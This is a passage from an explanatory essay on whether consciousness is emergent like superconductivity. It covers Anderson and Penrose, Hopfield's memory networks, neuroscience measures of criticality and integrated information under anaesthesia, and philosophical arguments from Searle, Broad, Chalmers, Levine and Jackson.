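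Most scientists doubt Penrose's quantum theory of consciousness. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* reports the common view that the brain is too warm and wet for delicate quantum states to influence its cells. IAI's sympathetic article *Penrose’s theory of consciousness supported by new quantum evidence* replies that this objection was never conclusive. Weinberg agreed that everything is ultimately quantum-mechanical, including the chemistry of the brain, but doubted that quantum mechanics would appear directly in a theory of the mind.

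Anderson reviewed Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* for *Nature* in 1994 under the title "Shadows of Doubt". When he reprinted the review, he added a definition of the "Penrose Fallacy", which the physics blog Condensed Concepts quotes. The fallacy is the belief that if "the great brain of the author" cannot solve several problems, they are really one problem. Penrose had linked consciousness, the fate of superpositions, and quantum gravity, but the fact that all three are hard is no evidence that they have a common solution.

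Superconductivity, Anderson's own field, turned out not to need new laws, which is a reason to hesitate before asking for them elsewhere. It also gives little support to quantum theories of the mind. Condensed Concepts presents Anderson's review as an answer to people who cite superconductivity as proof that large-scale quantum effects could matter in living things.

Penrose extended his case in his 1995 Tanner Lectures, which became *The Large, the Small and the Human Mind*. According to Times Higher Education's *On being 'dead-alive'* (1997), his general claim is that several problems in current science will need radically new theories. Anderson reviewed this book in *Nature* as well, in April 1997, under the title "Mind over Matter".

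### The greatest puzzle of all

Anderson rejected Penrose's answer but still thought the question was open. Mermin picked out two remarks from Anderson's collected essays, one calling consciousness a major deep problem that "may take most of the 21st century to solve" and the other describing its emergence as "the greatest puzzle of all". Mermin contrasted this attitude with that of a very distinguished colleague. When Mermin complained that the colleague's Theory of Everything did not address consciousness, the colleague replied that consciousness is an illusion.

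Anderson's remarks show that he thought consciousness was real and emergent, and that scientists might eventually explain it. They do not show whether he meant the hard problem or only the easy ones. Chalmers thought the easy problems might take roughly a century to solve, so someone who meant only those could have written the same words. The remarks also do not show that Anderson thought consciousness was strongly emergent, because he used "emergent" for superconductivity too, which an ideal reasoner could derive from quantum mechanics.

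Anderson identified consciousness as a puzzle but did not derive it from physics. He could say which symmetry breaks in a superconductor, what the electrons do when it breaks, and why a current then flows without resistance. But neither he nor Weinberg proposed an order parameter or mechanism for consciousness, or a bridge principle connecting the state of a brain with an experience.

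## What has the physics of many parts explained about the brain so far?

Anderson's field has produced an explanation of one thing minds do. The physicist John Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) showed how a memory could be a collective state of many simple units, much as magnetism is a collective state of many atoms. Hopfield, who like Anderson worked at Bell Laboratories, based his model partly on the physics of disordered magnets, a field Anderson had helped to found. The model earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

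Neuroscientists have since used similar ideas to study what changes in a brain when a person loses consciousness. They have found measurable differences, but they don't have an explanation as complete as Hopfield's account of memory.

### From spin glasses to memory

A *spin glass* is a metal such as copper with a few magnetic atoms, often manganese, scattered through it at random. Some pairs of magnetic atoms tend to point the same way and others opposite ways, depending on the distance between them. These tendencies often conflict. If each of three atoms tends to point opposite to the other two, and one points up and another down, the third must point the same way as one of them. A spin glass therefore has a great many arrangements that are stable against small changes, and the one it settles into depends on where it started. Anderson and the physicist Sam Edwards published an influential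 model of these materials in 1975.

In a real spin glass, the stable arrangements are accidents of where the atoms happen to be. Hopfield's idea was to choose the interactions so that the stable arrangements are the ones somebody wants to store. He wanted a memory that could supply a whole item from a part of it. His example was a reference to a 1941 paper by H. A. Kramers and G. H. Wannier, which the memory should find from "& Wannier, (1941)" or even from the misspelling "Vannier". (The paper is about the Ising model.)

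The network has $N$ units, loosely modelled on neurons, and each unit has a connection to every other. Hopfield's units took the value 1 when firing and 0 when not, but the arithmetic is simpler in a version with $+1$ and $-1$, which he also considered. Call the value of unit $i$ in a pattern $\xi_i$. To store $n$ patterns, set the strength or *weight* of the connection between units $i$ and $j$ to

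$$w_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{n} \xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}, \qquad w_{ii} = 0 .$$

Each pattern adds 1 to the weight if the two units agree and subtracts 1 if they differ. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that brains learn similarly, by strengthening connections between neurons that are active together.

To recall a pattern, start the network in some state $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and let the units update one at a time in random order. Each unit adds up its inputs, $h_i = \sum_j w_{ij}s_j$, and becomes $+1$ if the total is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Hopfield defined an energy for the whole network, which has the same form as the energy of a set of interacting magnets:

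$$E = -\tfrac12 \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\,s_i s_j .$$

If unit $i$ changes by $\Delta s_i$, the energy changes by $-\Delta s_i\,h_i$. A unit only changes towards the sign of its input, so $\Delta s_i$ and $h_i$ have the same sign and the energy falls. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually reach one where changing any single unit would not lower the energy, and it stops there.

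Suppose that four units store the single pattern $(+,+,-,-)$. The weight is $+1$ between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and it is $-1$ for the other four pairs. In the stored pattern, each of the six pairs contributes $-1$ to the energy, so $E = -6$. Now start the network in the state $(+,-,-,-)$, with unit 2 wrong. Three pairs now contribute $+1$ instead, so $E = 0$. The input to unit 2 is

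$$h_2 = (+1)(+1) + (-1)(-1) + (-1)(-1) = +3,$$

so unit 2 becomes $+$. The inputs to units 1, 3 and 4 are $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$, which match their current values, so none of them changes if it updates first. The network therefore returns to the stored pattern. It does so although no unit has a copy of the pattern to check itself against.

The same arithmetic gives the fate of all 16 possible starting states:

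| Units that differ from the stored pattern | Number of states | Energy | Where the network ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | The stored pattern |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | The stored pattern |
| 2 | 6 | +2 | Either one, depending on which unit updates first |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | The mirror image, (−,−,+,+) |
| 4 | 1 | −6 | The mirror image, (−,−,+,+) |

The mirror image is as stable as the pattern, because reversing every unit leaves the energy unchanged. The network settles into one of the two, which is another case of broken symmetry, like the two lopsided states of ammonia.

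### Where the memory is

When the network stores several patterns, they interfere with one another. The input to each unit has a part of size about $N$ that comes from the pattern the network is recalling, and this part always pushes the right way. The other $n-1$ patterns contribute about $(n-1)N$ terms of $+1$ or $-1$ at random, which typically add up to about $\sqrt{(n-1)N}$. The signal therefore exceeds the noise by a factor of about

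$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{(n-1)N}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{n-1}},$$

so what matters is the number of patterns per unit.

Hopfield tested this with simulated networks of 100 units. With 5 random patterns, the network almost always recalled them perfectly. With 15, about half of the patterns led to a stable state with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest led to quite different states. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. In 1985, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used the mathematics of spin glasses to calculate a limit of about 0.138 for very large networks, so 1,000 units can hold about 138 patterns. The network goes through a phase transition at this limit. Just below it, the network recalls a pattern with fewer than 2% of the units wrong, and just above it, recall collapses.

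This network stores each memory across all its connections. In a network of 1,000 units, storing one pattern changes all 499,500 connections, so each connection carries a trace of every pattern. Examining a single connection would show only how often its two units agree across all the patterns. If some connections fail, recall gradually worsens for all the memories instead of failing completely for one.

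The network's memory depends little on the details of its units and connections. When Hopfield replaced each weight with its sign, the network could still store about 64% as many patterns. It also kept working, though with more errors, when each connection ran in only one direction, as a real synapse does. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984) extended the result to units that respond smoothly instead of switching between two values. Hopfield had set out to find properties that do not depend on such details, and compared them to sound waves, which require molecules to collide but do not depend on the exact force between them. This insensitivity to detail resembles universality, though it is less exact.

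Hopfield's explanation fits Kim's account of reduction. It defines remembering as recovering a whole pattern from part of it, and shows that a network with these weights must do this. Memory of this kind is therefore weakly emergent. The derivation needed two new concepts, an energy for the whole network and the idea that its stable states are memories.

Hopfield's network is still an idealisation. In his simulations of 30 units with five patterns, about 10% of random starting states ended in meaningless stable states. Patterns that were too similar tended to merge, and he could not get the network to replay a sequence of more than four patterns. McKenzie distinguishes toy models, which have as few ingredients as possible and may reveal what a phenomenon minimally requires, from effective theories, which describe a real system accurately at some scale. Hopfield's network is a toy model of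 the brain. It may be fairly accurate for one part, the CA3 region of the hippocampus, which many neuroscientists think retrieves memories in roughly this way.

### The edge of chaos

Few people would say that the four units feel anything when they correct an error. To study experience, neuroscientists compare conscious brains with unconscious ones. General anaesthesia is useful for this because the person recovers within minutes or hours and the anatomy of the brain stays the same, so any difference must be in what the neurons are doing.

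One hypothesis is that a conscious brain stays near a critical point, like the Ising grid at the temperature where magnetism first appears. According to *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics*, such a system can respond to the widest range of signals and is especially good at storing and transmitting information. For many years, the main evidence was that bursts of neural activity come in all sizes, which follow a power law. But systems that are not near a critical point can also produce such bursts, and a power law does not show which kind of critical point a system is near.

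Toker, Pappas and colleagues (2022), in *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics*, therefore tested for a specific one, the boundary between stable and chaotic behaviour. Start two copies of a system in almost the same state, a small distance $d_0$ apart. After a time $t$ the distance is roughly

$$d(t) \approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t} .$$

Small differences grow if the *Lyapunov exponent* $\lambda$ is positive, which makes the system chaotic, and die away if it is negative. With $\lambda = 1$ per second, a difference grows about 22,000-fold in ten seconds, and with $\lambda = -1$ it shrinks by the same factor. The critical point is at $\lambda = 0$.

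Nobody can restart a brain from almost the same state, so the team began with a computer model of the slow electrical waves in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They ran it with settings for waking, anaesthesia and seizures, and with 773 others. They also measured each simulated signal's *Lempel–Ziv complexity*, or how hard it was to compress, because a signal that repeats itself carries little information. Complexity was highest near the critical point. In the model, the waking brain was near that point, slightly on the chaotic side, while anaesthesia was deep in chaos and seizures were on the stable side, where activity is repetitive.

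The team then turned to real recordings, using a statistical test for chaos that needs only a single recorded signal. In the simulations, its results correlated strongly ($r = 0.84$) with the true exponent. The recordings agreed with the model:

| State | Subjects | Recording | Chaos compared with waking | Complexity compared with waking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 3 people with epilepsy, 2 macaques | Electrodes on the cortex | Higher | Lower |
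| Generalised seizure | 3 people with epilepsy | Electrodes on the cortex (2), magnetic sensors outside the head (1) | Lower | Lower |
| LSD | 16 people | Magnetic sensors outside the head | Slightly lower | Higher |

The LSD result is the most interesting because it contradicts what one might expect, that a psychedelic would make the brain more chaotic. If the waking brain is on the chaotic side of the critical point, a drug that brings it closer to that point should make its activity less chaotic and richer. People whose brains became less chaotic tended to rate the experience as more intense, with a correlation of 0.55.

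Toker and colleagues also turned the test into an index of closeness to the critical point. They tried it on 12 subjects with recordings from both conscious and unconscious periods, including four patients recovering from brain injuries. The index was higher during conscious periods, and it rose in all four patients as they recovered. It also correlated with complexity, at 0.66. But the team tried 19 values of the index's adjustable setting on these same subjects, and only one gave a difference that survived correction for multiple tests, so the index needs testing on new patients.

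Toker's team also contradicted earlier work by Solovey and colleagues, who had reported that propofol, a common anaesthetic, makes the cortex of macaques more stable. Toker's team found less stability in the same recordings that supplied two of Solovey's four datasets. The two teams defined stability differently. Solovey's method assumes that the signals are linear and random, and Toker's team found that its signals were not. It also warned that the test for chaos is sensitive to how one filters the data and might place the waking brain on the wrong side of the boundary.

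*Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* (Toker, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a second study by an overlapping team, extended the idea to the *thalamus*, which lies deep in the brain and relays signals to and from the cortex. According to a review, *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, the team found that both regions operate near the edge of chaos during waking, and that closeness to the edge predicts how strongly information passes between them. According to the same review, nobody has yet tested this directly with recordings from the thalamus of patients with lasting disorders of consciousness.

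If all these findings hold up, consciousness would go with a region near the boundary of chaos, and would be lost if the brain moved too far from that boundary on either side. It would not be a phase of the brain in the way that magnetism is a phase of iron, because waking and anaesthesia are both on the chaotic side in this account, with no phase boundary between them. Toker's team says that chaos breaks a mathematical symmetry, but that symmetry would be broken in both states.

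### Information that only the whole carries

Other researchers measure how much information the parts of a brain carry jointly. Information can be *redundant*, *unique* or *synergistic*. If you close one eye, you can still see most of the scene because much of the information from the two eyes is redundant. You lose the edge of your view, which was unique to the closed eye. You also lose much of your sense of depth, which relies on synergistic information that comes from comparing the two images and that neither eye provides alone.

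Two coin tosses give an example of pure synergy. Let $Z$ be 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. Someone who sees only one coin still has a 50% chance of guessing $Z$ correctly, so one coin carries no information about it. Someone who sees both knows $Z$ for certain, so together they carry one bit. In general, the information that two sources $X$ and $Y$ provide about a target $Z$ splits into four parts:

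$$I(X,Y;Z) = \text{Red} + \text{Unique}_X + \text{Unique}_Y + \text{Syn} .$$

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024), in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, applied this to brain scans. Their sources were the past activity of two brain regions and their target was the future activity of the same two regions. This gives a measure of how much a system is more than the sum of its parts. An older version of the measure, from 2008, takes the information that the pair's past carries about its future and subtracts what each region's past carries about its own future:

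$$\Phi = I(\text{pair}) - I(X) - I(Y) .$$

Suppose that two units take random new values at every moment, except that whether they match never changes. Each unit's past reveals nothing about its own future, but the pair's past reveals one bit, so $\Phi = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. Now suppose that the two units are permanent copies of each other, both stuck at the result of a single coin toss. The pair's past carries one bit and so does each unit's, which gives $\Phi = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. A negative amount of integration makes no sense. The formula has subtracted the same bit twice, so the team used a revised measure that adds the redundant information back:

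$$\Phi_R = \Phi + \text{Red} .$$

This leaves the first example at 1 and corrects the second to 0.

The study was an attempt to combine two theories of consciousness. In *global neuronal workspace theory*, information becomes conscious when a central network of brain regions broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. In *integrated information theory*, consciousness is integrated information, wherever it occurs. In scans of 100 healthy people at rest, the team measured the interactions between all 102,831 pairs of 454 brain regions. They defined a "synergistic workspace" as the regions whose interactions are unusually rich in synergy. Within it, the regions that gather information from many parts of the brain were mainly in the *default mode network*, which is involved in memory and in thinking about oneself. The regions that send out copies of information were mainly in a network involved in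 demanding tasks.

They then compared 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, and 22 patients with lasting disorders of consciousness after brain injury. They looked for connections that lost integrated information in both groups and regained it when the volunteers woke. Nearly all of the regions involved were in the workspace, mostly in the default mode network, and all of them were gatherers. The older $\Phi$ showed no loss common to anaesthesia and brain injury. Some connections, especially in the front of the brain, gained integrated information during unconsciousness, though these gains varied with the method of analysis.

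### The same test in four species

A larger study by an overlapping team, *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, provides a partial replication. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) measured $\Phi_R$ in 15 people, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice, using several anaesthetics. Average integrated information fell under anaesthesia in every species, except with one drug combination in mice, and rose again when the human volunteers recovered.

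The most informative experiment was on two macaques kept under propofol while the researchers stimulated the central thalamus with an electric current. The animals woke up with the drug still in their blood, and their integrated information increased, so integrated information cannot simply be a sign of whether the drug is present. Stimulating a different part of the thalamus did not wake them. At high voltage, this had no detectable effect on integrated information, but at low voltage it produced a small increase, so integrated information can rise a little without any sign of waking.

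The team also used four measures of information flow to predict how awake the macaques appeared on a scale from 0 to 11. Together the four accounted for 57% of the variation. $\Phi_R$ was the best of them and accounted for about half of that 57%, so most of the variation in wakefulness has other causes or is noise.

The 2024 study found the shared losses of integration in the default mode network, whereas the 2026 study found the greatest losses in regions that handle vision, touch and movement, and smaller ones in the default mode network. The overall fall in integration therefore has better support than the claim that a particular set of regions is the core of consciousness. The 2026 study also connected the effect to a lower level, the kind of link between sciences that Anderson described. In people, macaques and mice, the regions that lost the most integration were those where the gene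 *PVALB*, which marks a type of neuron that inhibits its neighbours, is most active.

### Rival measures and a common weakness

The most widely tested rival is the *perturbational complexity index*. Researchers apply a magnetic pulse to a person's head and record the electrical response across the scalp. In a conscious brain, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local and varies little. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* that doctors already use the index to assess patients with brain injuries. Integrated information theory inspired the index, but the results fit global neuronal workspace theory about equally well, so they don't show which theory is right.

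No one has calculated the theory's own quantity, $\Phi$, for a brain either. The current version requires comparing every possible way of dividing a system into parts. A system of just 30 units can be divided in two in 536,870,911 ways, and the comparison also includes divisions into three or more parts. Barrett and colleagues add that $\Phi$ is not defined well enough for real physical systems, and that measures such as $\Phi_R$ are stand-ins for it, not approximations. They therefore distinguish a "strong" theory, in which consciousness is identical to the theory's quantities, from a "weak" one, which looks for quantities that help to explain consciousness in particular experiments. The results from brain scans and magnetic pulses support only the weak theory.

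Another problem is that synergy can fall for reasons other than loss of consciousness. *Synergistic and redundant information dynamics are modulated by Alzheimer's disease* reports lower synergy in every brain region in people with Alzheimer's disease, who are awake and have experiences. Low synergy may therefore be a general sign that a brain is working badly. *Time-varying synergy/redundancy dominance in the human cerebral cortex* instead measures synergy from moment to moment among groups of more than two regions, including synergy that averages over pairs may miss.

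All of these measures also need an independent way of telling who is conscious, and researchers usually rely on behaviour. Toker's team counted a brain-injured patient as conscious if the patient could answer questions or make clearly purposeful movements. The 2024 study counted volunteers as unconscious once they stopped responding to speech. But as *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states* points out, people can be conscious without responding. Luppi and colleagues cite reports of dreaming in up to 27% of cases under anaesthesia, and they concede that some of their volunteers may have been conscious but cut off from the world. In the 2026 study, ketamine lowered integrated information in macaques, yet people who wake from ketamine anaesthesia often describe vivid dreams. The measure may therefore track whether an animal can interact with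 its surroundings rather than whether it has any experience.

Better experiments could reduce this problem, for example by waking people and asking what they were dreaming. But they would still link a brain measurement to a report, and researchers would have to assume that the report reflects an experience. Physicists could explain the link between temperature and the motion of molecules, but the link between brain activity and consciousness is so far only a correlation. Luppi and colleagues say that they do not take synergy to be consciousness or to cause it.

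### Explaining experience one property at a time

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who co-wrote the 2026 review of integrated information theory, thinks this is a reason to change the question. In Carroll's interview *Anil Seth on Emergence, Information, and Consciousness*, he proposes explaining why experiences are the way they are in terms of what happens in brains and bodies. He calls this, slightly tongue in cheek, the "real problem" of consciousness. He accepts that experiences exist without trying to explain why, divides them into their properties, and looks for a mechanism to account for each one.

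Integrated information theory attempts this kind of explanation with grid networks. A blank wall looks spread out. You can pick out any patch of it, and patches overlap, touch and contain one another. The theory can be applied to a flat sheet of neurons, each connected only to its immediate neighbours. In the theory, a group of neurons is a genuine part of the system only if every way of dividing it cuts a connection, so a connected patch of the sheet qualifies and two separate patches taken together do not. The patches of neurons therefore overlap and contain one another as the patches of the wall do. For a chain of neurons whose connections all run in one direction, the theory gives a structure with a before and an after, which its supporters compare to the feeling that time flows.

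If this is right, it would explain why seeing has a different structure from, say, smelling. That would be a real achievement, but it would not explain why a sheet of neurons has any experience. An engineer could wire up a computer chip in the same pattern, and the match with the wall would be just as good. Integrated information theory deals with this by starting from experience and working back to the physical systems that could have it, and strong versions then assert that the two are identical. On such a view physics would determine consciousness, but the identity would be an assumption of the theory, not a result derived from physics.

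Seth answers this worry by comparing consciousness with life, which people once thought no mechanism could explain. Biologists explained metabolism, growth, reproduction and heredity separately rather than tackling that problem directly, and by the end nobody felt the need for a life force. Seth hopes that the hard problem will dissolve in a "similar though not identical way", but he says that this is not guaranteed.

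Hopfield's work on memory gives this hope some support. Retrieving a memory once seemed to be something only a mind could do, but it turned out to follow from simple units and their connections. Remembering is something a system does, however, so it belongs with Chalmers's easy problems. Seth's programme can explain in the same piecemeal way why one experience differs from another. Whether it can also remove the question of why there is experience at all depends on whether experience, like life, is nothing more than the properties that scientists explain one by one.

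## Is consciousness like superconductivity, or a different kind of case?

Superconductivity baffled physicists for decades before they showed that it follows from the quantum mechanics of electrons. Some philosophers and scientists expect that consciousness will likewise turn out to follow from physics. They accept that it is emergent, but only in the sense that many ordinary properties of matter are. Others think that experience differs in kind from everything physicists have explained so far, so more progress of the same sort would never explain it.

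### The liquidity of water

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) made the best-known comparison between consciousness and an ordinary property of matter. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), quoted in Robinson's *Searle and Subjectivity* (2023), he called consciousness an emergent property of the brain "in the utterly harmless sense" in which liquidity is an emergent property of water. Water molecules hold together but keep sliding past one another, so together they flow and take the shape of their container, which no single molecule does.

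Searle argues in *The Problem of Consciousness* that neurons cause conscious states, and that those states are features of the whole brain, not an extra substance. Just as you cannot pick one molecule out of a glass of water and say that it is wet, you cannot point to one neuron and say that it is thinking about your grandmother. In a talk, *Our shared condition*, he adds that a brain can change from conscious to unconscious, much as water can change from liquid to solid when its molecules behave differently.

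Searle did not claim to know how neurons do this. He thought finding out might take a revolution in neurobiology, and he admitted the analogy was imperfect. But he insisted that people can know that one thing causes another before they know how. Doctors had known for about seventy years that aspirin relieves pain when John Vane worked out the mechanism in 1971.

In *Searle on Mind and Brain*, the philosopher Colin McGinn says he thinks the analogy backfires. He points out that anyone who understands how water molecules move can see why a large number of them should flow, but nothing we know about neurons shows why a large number of them should have a mind. He is too sweeping about thought, since Hopfield's network shows how connections between simple units can produce a memory. But nobody has shown anything similar for feeling.

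Todd Feinberg, a psychiatrist and neurologist, and Jon Mallatt, a biologist, have tried to fill in the biology. Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, divide the history of consciousness into three stages:

| Stage | First appeared | Some of what it added |
|---|---|---|
| Life | About 3.7 billion years ago | A membrane around the cell's chemistry, metabolism, reproduction |
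| Simple nervous systems | About 580 million years ago | Fast signals, reflexes, rhythmic movement |
| Complex brains | 560–520 million years ago | Eyes that form images, maps of the surroundings, many kinds of neuron, two-way links between brain regions |

They count an animal as having conscious images if its senses send the brain point-by-point maps that converge there, and as having feelings if it can learn in complex ways from good and bad experiences. Only vertebrates, arthropods (such as insects and crabs) and cephalopods (such as octopuses) meet both criteria. These groups evolved complex brains separately, so on this view consciousness arose three times and is multiply realisable.

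Feinberg and Mallatt then list the general features of emergent systems, such as many interacting parts, several levels and influences that run in both directions between levels. Complex brains have all of these features to an extreme degree. Feinberg and Mallatt conclude that consciousness is ordinary emergence on a much larger scale, and that it looks different in kind only because of that scale.

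The match shows that conscious brains are complex systems, but an economy also has many interacting parts, several levels and two-way influences, and few people think that an economy feels anything. Sensory maps and learning are supposed to make the difference, but Feinberg and Mallatt assume from the start that an animal with these has experiences, which is the link they set out to explain. Villarreal (2024), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and Neurobiological Naturalism*, objects that their claim to have closed the gap is premature and misunderstands what separates the hard problem from the easy ones.

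### The smell of ammonia

The British philosopher C. D. Broad had described the difficulty almost a century earlier. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), he imagined a "mathematical archangel", an early version of the ideal reasoner, who could do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. Broad then took a typical passage about ammonia from a chemistry book and asked how much of it the archangel could deduce without ever coming across the substance.

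Broad did not know whether chemistry followed from physics. As far as anyone could tell in 1925, the law connecting the properties of silver chloride with those of silver and chlorine was "unique and ultimate", and chemists could discover it only by studying silver chloride. But he thought that if chemistry did follow from physics, the archangel could deduce everything in the passage except the smell.

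Erwin Schrödinger published his equation the next year, and in 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* names quantum chemistry as one of the developments that made Broad's kind of emergentism unpopular. Scientists can now account for each of his statements about ammonia:

| What the chemistry book says | The explanation |
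|---|---|
| Nitrogen and hydrogen combine in an electric discharge | The discharge breaks up nitrogen molecules, whose two atoms otherwise hold each other in a very strong triple bond |
| Ammonia has three hydrogen atoms to one of nitrogen | A nitrogen atom has three unpaired electrons, and each pairs up with the electron of a hydrogen atom |
| It is a gas | Its molecules attract one another too weakly to stay together above −33 °C |
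| It dissolves readily in water | The nitrogen has another pair of outer electrons, which attracts the hydrogen atoms of water molecules |
| It has a pungent and characteristic smell | It dissolves in the moist lining of the nose and makes nerve endings fire |

The explanation in the last row stops where Broad said it would. He granted that the archangel could predict changes in the lining of the nose and in the olfactory nerves. It could also predict that people would screw up their faces and back away, and even that chemists would write the word "pungent" in their books, since writing is a movement of the hand. But Broad held that the archangel could not know that a smell would accompany these changes, let alone that particular smell, unless somebody told it or it had smelled ammonia for itself.

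Statistical models can now predict from a molecule's structure roughly how people will describe its smell, but only after researchers have fitted the models to thousands of descriptions by people who have smelled other molecules.

Broad separated what things do, such as combining or digesting, from what he called "pure qualities", such as red. Chalmers draws a similar line between emergent behaviour and emergent qualities, and thinks consciousness is the only emergent quality. Broad left open whether chemical behaviour was emergent, and quantum mechanics showed that it was not emergent in his sense. But he claimed to have established that pure qualities are emergent, and the explanation of the ammonia molecule does not affect that claim.

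Broad's list of qualities should make us cautious, though, because it included temperature, which turned out to be two things. One is what a thermometer measures, which in a gas is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, and physicists can derive how it behaves. The other is how heat feels, which physics has not accounted for.

### Structure and dynamics

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, turned Broad's example into a general argument:

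1. Physicists describe the world in terms of structure and dynamics. They say how things are arranged in space and time, what mathematical states they can be in, and how those states change.
2. Whatever one can deduce from such a description is also a matter of structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not truths about structure and dynamics.
4. So nobody, not even an ideal reasoner, could deduce truths about experience from physics.

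Electric charge illustrates the first premise. Physicists say that like charges repel, that the force between them falls with the square of the distance, and that moving charges produce magnetic fields. All of this describes what charged things do to one another. Relativity and quantum mechanics added unfamiliar structures and new rules for how those structures change, but nothing of another kind.

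A glider in the Game of Life is a surprising consequence of the rules, but it is still a pattern of cells that changes over time. Chalmers says that a deduction from one level to another needs a "conceptual hook", which is close to Ernest Nagel's idea of a bridge principle. Physicists could connect temperature with molecular motion because they already had an account of what temperature does, such as raising the pressure of a gas. If our concept of pain is not about what pain does, a description of neurons gives us nothing to attach that concept to.

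Stoljar, in *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, objects that the argument depends on what "structure" means. If a structural truth is one about relations, each premise has counterexamples. Physicists also describe properties that are not relations. Truths about relations can entail truths that are not about relations. For example, if three points are 3, 4 and 5 metres apart, the triangle they form has an area of 6 square metres, and area is a property of the triangle alone. And some truths about experience are about relations, such as that one pain is worse than another.

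These are good objections to that version, but a defender can use a broader definition, on which a truth is structural if one can state it entirely in terms of space, time, cause and mathematics. The area of a triangle then counts as structural, and the second premise is hard to deny except in trivial cases, such as deducing "the Earth is round or I am in pain" from "the Earth is round". The third premise needs to be true of only some facts about experience. A theory of the brain might well explain why pains differ in strength and why orange lies between red and yellow. The argument still works if the fact that these states feel like something is not structural.

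Stoljar's other way out is that a future physics might differ in kind from ours. He takes the idea from Thomas Nagel, who thought that understanding the mind would require "entirely new intellectual tools". Chalmers replies that physicists introduce new properties to explain structure and dynamics, so it is hard to see why they would ever need anything else. Nobody can rule out Stoljar's possibility, but it does not help an ideal reasoner who has only the kind of physics we know. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether experience is more than structure and dynamics.

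### Superconductivity and pain

To say that tin is a superconductor below 3.72 degrees above absolute zero is to say that its electrical resistance vanishes and that it expels magnetic fields. The theory of electron pairs explains both effects. It also predicts the energy needed to break up a pair in the coldest metal, in terms of the temperature $T_c$ at which superconductivity begins:

$$E = 3.53\,kT_c .$$

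For tin, this gives 1.13 thousandths of an electronvolt, and the measured value is about 1.15. Somebody who accepted all this and then asked why the tin was superconducting would not have understood the word "superconducting". Chalmers similarly argues that someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but still asks how it is a gene, is making a conceptual mistake.

A stubbed toe often hurts twice, first sharply and then with a slow burn, because two kinds of nerve fibre carry the signal. The fast ones conduct at around 15 metres per second and the slow ones, called C-fibres, at around 1 metre per second. The spinal cord is about a metre from the toe, so the signals arrive after roughly 0.07 seconds and 1 second. Physiologists can also explain why you pull your foot back, stop thinking about anything else and look where you are going next time.

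Someone can understand all of this and still ask why the slow signal burns, or why it feels like anything. The philosopher Joseph Levine named this the *explanatory gap* in 1983. In a passage that Feinberg and Mallatt quote, he wrote that the discovery of C-fibre firing leaves unexplained "why pain should feel the way it does", because the firing fits that feeling no better than it would fit another. Levine was describing a gap in our understanding, which might or might not correspond to a gap in nature, and he did not conclude that pain is non-physical.

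Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher, offered a stronger argument in 1982, the *knowledge argument*. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived all her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If so, she did not know every fact before, and the physical facts are not all the facts. Chalmers mentions a real scientist in a similar position, the Norwegian Knut Nordby, who studied vision and had no colour vision.

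Some physicalists, who think that everything is physical, say that Mary gains only an ability, such as imagining or recognising red. Others say that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Feinberg and Mallatt give a related answer to Broad. They agree that the archangel could not know the smell of ammonia, but see this as a harmless "experiential gap", because some knowledge comes only from having an experience, even in a completely physical world. Feinberg (2025) adds that science can fully explain why the gap exists.

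This explains well why the archangel could not know what ammonia smells *like*. The same distinction applied to Weinberg's remark that only George could know how it feels to be George. But Broad also said that the archangel could not know that ammonia would have any smell at all. That does not seem to be something one learns only by experience, since people born without a sense of smell know from other people that ammonia smells of something. The archangel has all the physical facts but nobody to tell it this. If it cannot work out from those facts that ammonia has a smell, it is missing a fact that can be stated in words.

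Feinberg and Mallatt's agreement with Broad is therefore a bigger problem for their position than they acknowledge. They call consciousness weakly emergent, but an ideal reasoner could derive any weakly emergent property.

### The comparison with vitalism

Like Seth, Searle compared consciousness with life, which many people a century ago thought chemistry could never explain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) imagined a vitalist, someone who believes in a special life force, listening to biologists explain growth, metabolism and reproduction and then complaining that they had left out the hard problem of life. Today we would say that there is nothing left to explain, and perhaps our descendants will say the same about consciousness.

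Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, replies that Dennett had to imagine this vitalist because real ones did not argue that way. They doubted that a mere mechanism could *do* what living things do. Hans Driesch, for example, separated the cells of a two-cell sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a whole, smaller larva. He thought no machine could be cut in half and still build the complete product, so something non-mechanical must be directing the cells.

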